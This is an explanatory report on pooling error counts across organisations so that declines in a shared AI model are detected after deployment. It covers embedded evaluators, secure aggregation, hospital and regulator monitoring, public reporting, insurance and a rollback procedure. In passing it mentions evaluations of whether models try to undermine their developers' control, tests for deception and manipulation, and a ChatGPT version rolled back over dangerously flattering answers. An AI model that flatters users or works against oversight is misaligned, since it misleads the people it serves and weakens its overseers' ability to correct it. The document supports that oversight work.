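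The consulting firm Accenture is more relevant here. Its work includes testing models, assessing their alignment and trying to break their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge could lead it to look for ordinary errors, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

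OpenAI says its first assessments cover alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), so they leave out customers' use. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

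The fourth assessor, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask OpenAI for more access, and the final report will list any requests that OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

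METR's broad access at Anthropic might allow it to ask about deployment quality, and Transluce could request the same access. Even without customer data, an assessor could usefully report whether the company compares each new model version with the previous one on ordinary work, and how small a decline that comparison could detect.

### Integrators in the same sector

Integrators have the best evidence of whether results were right, and those in one sector tend to define errors in similar ways. A trade association of insurers could collect monthly counts while each member kept its customers' files, as the healthcare organisations in the FDA's Sentinel system do. It would need only 64 members of the size in the example to detect the shift in a month.

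Members would worry about what their counts revealed. Competition law in the EU and the US restricts rivals from exchanging information that could help them coordinate prices or output. An error count reveals little about either, but the number of audited tasks can reveal output. If rivals know that an insurer audits one claim in forty, they can work out from a report of 500 audits that it handled 20,000 claims. The association could avoid this by having every member audit the same number of tasks and by publishing only totals.

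Members need not even trust the association with their individual counts. Suppose three insurers find 10, 12 and 14 errors. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts:

| Insurer | Errors | Agreed with A | Agreed with B | Agreed with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | +37 | +52 | 99 |
| B | 12 | −37 | – | +18 | −7 |
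| C | 14 | −52 | −18 | – | −56 |

Nobody can work out an insurer's real figure from the number it sends alone, but the numbers add up to 36, the true total. Cryptographers call this secure aggregation. Its drawback is that the association can't identify a member that typed 140 instead of 14. Each insurer could also calculate its own CUSUM and send it in the same disguised form. The association would then have the sum of CUSUMs, which detects uneven shifts better than simple totals do.

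Recruiting members may be harder than protecting their data. In the example, detecting the shift after one month instead of twelve saves each integrator at most $26,400, and much of that would go to its customers. If 999 others already belong, one more hardly changes how soon the pool detects the shift, so an integrator can stay out and still benefit when the provider makes the repair. Members may also fear that a customer's lawyer could demand the figures in court. An association could reward members by sending them the detailed warnings first, but a requirement in the provider's contract would probably bring in more members.

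### Health care

The most developed proposals are for hospitals. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that hospitals should monitor a language model by capability instead of by task. Hospitals monitor by task because older AI models were each trained for a single purpose, such as predicting sepsis. A language model uses its ability to summarise in many tasks, so a weakness in summarising can affect all of them.

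In their invented example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally find information missing in each kind of document, but too rarely to notice a pattern. When the hospital combines the errors from all three tasks, it discovers that the model omits information once the input passes a certain length. Shortening the input fixes the problem in all three.

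Combining tasks works well here because the errors have an identifiable cause. It would help less with a slight decline across all of a hospital's work. With 500 audits for each of the three tasks, the shift in the running example would add 4.5 errors. That is less than the standard error of 5.4, so a manager could easily attribute the increase to chance. About 22 such hospitals would have to combine their audits to detect the shift reliably in a month.

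Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that institutions could work together in a "monitoring commons". Each institution would have to record its use of AI in a standard way, for example with the MedLog logging protocol, but would not share patients' data or models. Other AI models would screen results often and cheaply, and people would review the cases they flagged. The thresholds for raising an alarm are still undecided.

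The paper warns that somebody has to be responsible for finding the cause of an alarm, because detecting a decline does not correct it. It also warns that clinicians who have relied on a model for years may have lost the skills to manage without it, so the hospital might be unable to switch the model off. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly practise important tasks without AI.

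*From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes measuring harm to patients directly. P(harm) is the estimated probability that a patient visit involving AI leads to an adverse outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time. Each estimate applies to one workflow and one model version, and adjusts for how ill the patients were.

The framework covers four ways in which harm can build up within a hospital or among its patients:

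- AI and clinicians disagree about complex patients.
- Clinicians accept AI advice too readily.
- Clinicians lose skills, or never learn them.
- Consumer AI tools misjudge how urgently someone needs care.

A fifth covers failures that many institutions share because they use the same vendor or underlying model. It is the one that would deal with a shared shift, and Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker call it "less mature" than the rest. They present all five as hypotheses to monitor, based on early evidence that often comes from past records or written test cases. They also disclose competing interests, including Loaiza-Bonilla's equity in two companies.

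Outcomes matter more than errors, but a small change in a model's error rate is much harder to detect from outcomes. Suppose 5% of patients have an adverse outcome anyway, and one in ten harmful errors causes an additional adverse outcome. If the harmful error rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, the adverse outcome rate rises by only 0.03 points. Detecting that rise in outcomes would take nearly eight million reviewed visits, while detecting the rise in errors would take 32,000 audited tasks. A hospital group would do better to count errors when checking whether a model has changed, and to use outcomes to decide which errors matter most.

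Both are proposals that nobody has yet tested across institutions.

### Regulators

In *Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose that governments link three kinds of information that are much less useful separately: which organisations use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

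Suppose 100 insurers use the model in the example and another 100 use different ones. Each group's customers normally send an ombudsman 2,000 complaints a month. If one extra error in 20 leads to a complaint, the version change adds 300 complaints a month. The ombudsman would notice the increase but would have no reason to connect it with AI. With a list of which insurers had switched to the new version and when, an analyst could see that complaints had risen by 15% for those insurers and not at all for the rest.

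A regulator could run pooled monitoring without new audits, but it would need to know which organisations use which version of an AI system. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that governments had no power to obtain such information routinely. Competition authorities could request some of it, mostly when investigating mergers. Companies can share sensitive business data with a public body, however. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes it for economic research.

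Stein and Dunlop warn that governments that scan people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, and they mention the option of monitoring only high-risk industries and businesses that use autonomous agents. The ombudsman's comparison avoids most of this danger because it needs only names, dates and counts. But the linked system exists only as a proposal, and a regulator that found a problem would still depend on the provider to fix it.

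### Reports from the public

Dai and colleagues propose that people who think an AI system has harmed them should be able to report it to a body that combines the reports and acts on patterns. The body could be the provider, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government agency or a campaign group. In one of their imagined cases, a hospital learns from the reports it collects that an AI tool for writing medical notes repeatedly makes mistakes about pregnancy complications. In another, reports of dangerously flattering answers lead OpenAI to restore an earlier version of ChatGPT.

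A similar system already works for vaccines. The US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System compares the number of reports of a side effect with the number normally expected. After COVID-19 vaccination, reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, exceeded the expected number. Existing databases of AI incidents don't make this comparison, because they mostly collect separate news events about many different systems. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI.

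Such reports are best at revealing harm concentrated in one group. Suppose one harmful error in 1,000 leads to a report, and the new version adds 10,000 errors a month, all affecting pregnant patients, who account for 1% of tasks. Total monthly reports rise from 400 to 410, a change nobody would notice, but reports from pregnant patients rise from 4 to 14. Even if an analyst checked 100 groups of this size in a month, the probability that any of them would reach 14 reports by chance would be below 1%.

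People can report a problem only if they know that something went wrong and that AI was involved. Few could name the model version, so the reporting body would have to get it from the integrator.

### Insurers

Insurers have a strong financial reason to worry about linked losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, said the industry could bear one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one provider's error. An insurer that covers many integrators could also pool data from its existing customers. If 100 customers like those in the example all sent it their audit counts, it could detect the shift in a month.

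Insurers' claims data would not reveal the shift. It costs each integrator at most $14,400 over six months. If each policy had a $25,000 deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, the insurer would receive no claims while the integrators together lost $14.4 million. A deductible applied to each mistake separately would exclude the typical $50 error even if it were only $100.

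Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that common business insurance policies often don't address false AI outputs or model drift (a change in a model's performance over time), so they may not cover such errors. Vendors' contracts also frequently limit the vendors' liability, which leaves the loss with the integrator or its customers.

Other policies cover AI by accident. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes cites a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under conventional policies that neither mention nor exclude them. The study also describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event causes $100 billion in direct losses. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit if firms bought more of it.

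Insurers have begun to exclude the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to do so, and since January 2026 a standard form has let insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some cyber insurers also limit what they pay for widespread events, which affect many unconnected customers through a shared supplier, as a shared shift would. The exclusions protect insurers from the losses Kalinich fears, but also leave them little reason to monitor the risk.

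Insurers that offer AI cover could make reporting monthly error counts a condition of the policy or a way to earn a discount. Either would give each integrator a reason to take part in pooled monitoring.

### A minimum record

Anthropic has built and used Clio, and vaccine regulators have long combined individual reports, but nobody appears to have pooled error counts for a shared AI model. In a simple first attempt, integrators could supply the counts, the provider could supply the dates of its changes, and a neutral body could do the analysis.

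Each integrator would send one record a month for each type of task:

| Field | Example | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and host | Version B, direct from the provider | To find what the affected integrators have in common |
| Task type | Insurance claims | To find a decline that affects only some work |
| Audited count | 500, chosen at random | To turn errors into a rate |
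| Error count | 12 | To detect the shift |
| Severity | 11 minor, 1 serious | To find a few errors that do most of the damage |

The neutral body would also need a code for each integrator, so it could compare each one with its own past record. The severity field only works if everyone applies the same simple rule, such as counting an error as serious if it cost somebody more than $1,000 or affected their health.

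The record leaves out customers' names, the text of requests and the integrator's total workload. The provider can estimate the workload from its own traffic when someone needs it to calculate the damage. An integrator could later add the number of AI drafts its staff corrected, which may reveal a change sooner. Requiring this number from the start would discourage small firms.

### From the alarm to the old version

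Suppose the provider in the example moves everyone to the new version on 1 March. The integrators send their March records by 5 April. The neutral body finds 11,500 errors in 500,000 audits, far above its alarm threshold of 10,300.

Its analyst first looks for innocent explanations, such as a group of integrators adopting a stricter definition of an error, or errors also rising among integrators that use other companies' models. In this case, the definitions have not changed, other models are unaffected, and the rise is similar for every type of task. This suggests that the model or the systems that run it caused the rise, but does not prove that the new version did.

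The integrators can settle this quickly because they already know the right answers to the tasks they audited in March. Each one runs the old version on 12 of those tasks, and a reviewer spends about an hour grading the results. That gives the group 12,000 direct comparisons. If only the new version fails on 0.5% of tasks and only the old version fails on 0.2%, the reviewers should find about 60 tasks of the first kind and 24 of the second. That difference is about four standard errors. This works only if the provider has kept the old version available.

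The provider's quickest response is to restore the old version, but the new one may fix a security flaw or translate much better. Kellogg and colleagues point out that better instructions or tools can often correct a weakness without switching models. The provider could also restore the old version by default and let customers who prefer the new one keep it.

If the group restores the old version on 15 April, it will have made 90,000 extra errors and done $3.6 million of damage, a quarter of what it would have done in six months. The May audits should show about 10,000 errors again. If they don't, the analyst has blamed the wrong cause.

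Some of the people harmed can still get their decisions corrected. Each integrator has handled 30,000 tasks since 1 March. If these are decisions to approve or refuse, the integrator can run the old version on all of them and review only those where the two versions disagree. Reviewing these roughly 210 cases would take about 18 hours and uncover about 150 wrong decisions. Another 540 would be missed because both versions made the same mistake.

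### Cost, privacy, false alarms and power

For integrators that already audit their work, pooling is cheap. If each spends an hour a month on its records at $40 an hour, and the neutral body employs five people at $15,000 a month each, pooling costs $115,000 a month, or about $1.4 million a year. Detecting the shift after one month instead of twelve would save $26.4 million, so the pool would pay for itself if it caught one such shift every 19 years. This estimate is optimistic, because complaints might reveal the shift sooner. If they did so after three months, the pool would have to catch one every three and a half years to break even.

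Integrators that do no audits would have to start, but each would need to audit fewer tasks as part of a pool than it would alone. Auditing 32 tasks a month at each of a thousand integrators would be enough to detect the shift, and would take a reviewer at each one less than three hours a month.

Counts contain no personal information, but they can reveal a company's results. If only two insurers in a country use a certain version, each can subtract its own errors from the published total and learn the other's. The neutral body could avoid this by publishing a figure only when at least ten integrators contribute to it.

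False alarms would become common if the analyst examined every combination of version, host and task type. With 300 combinations and a threshold of three standard errors for each, chance alone would produce about five false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to four would reduce this to one every nine years, but some smaller shifts would be missed. An alarm should lead to a direct comparison of the two versions before any return to the old one. A false alarm would then take up about 1,000 hours of the group's reviewers' time, which is annoying but much less harmful than withdrawing a good model by mistake.

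The most difficult objection to pooled monitoring is that it gives power to whoever holds the data. They would know before anyone else that a leading model had got worse, and could sell that knowledge to investors or competitors, or keep quiet to protect the provider. If they named integrators with high error rates, the others would soon start to under-report their errors.

Dai and colleagues cite American aviation's safety reporting system, through which pilots and others describe incidents, as one of their models. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator and removes names from the reports, so people can admit mistakes without reporting themselves to the agency that could punish them. An AI pool could copy this separation by keeping individual records from both providers and regulators. It could also publish its totals on a fixed date each month, whatever they were, so that nobody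 could delay bad news or trade on it for long.
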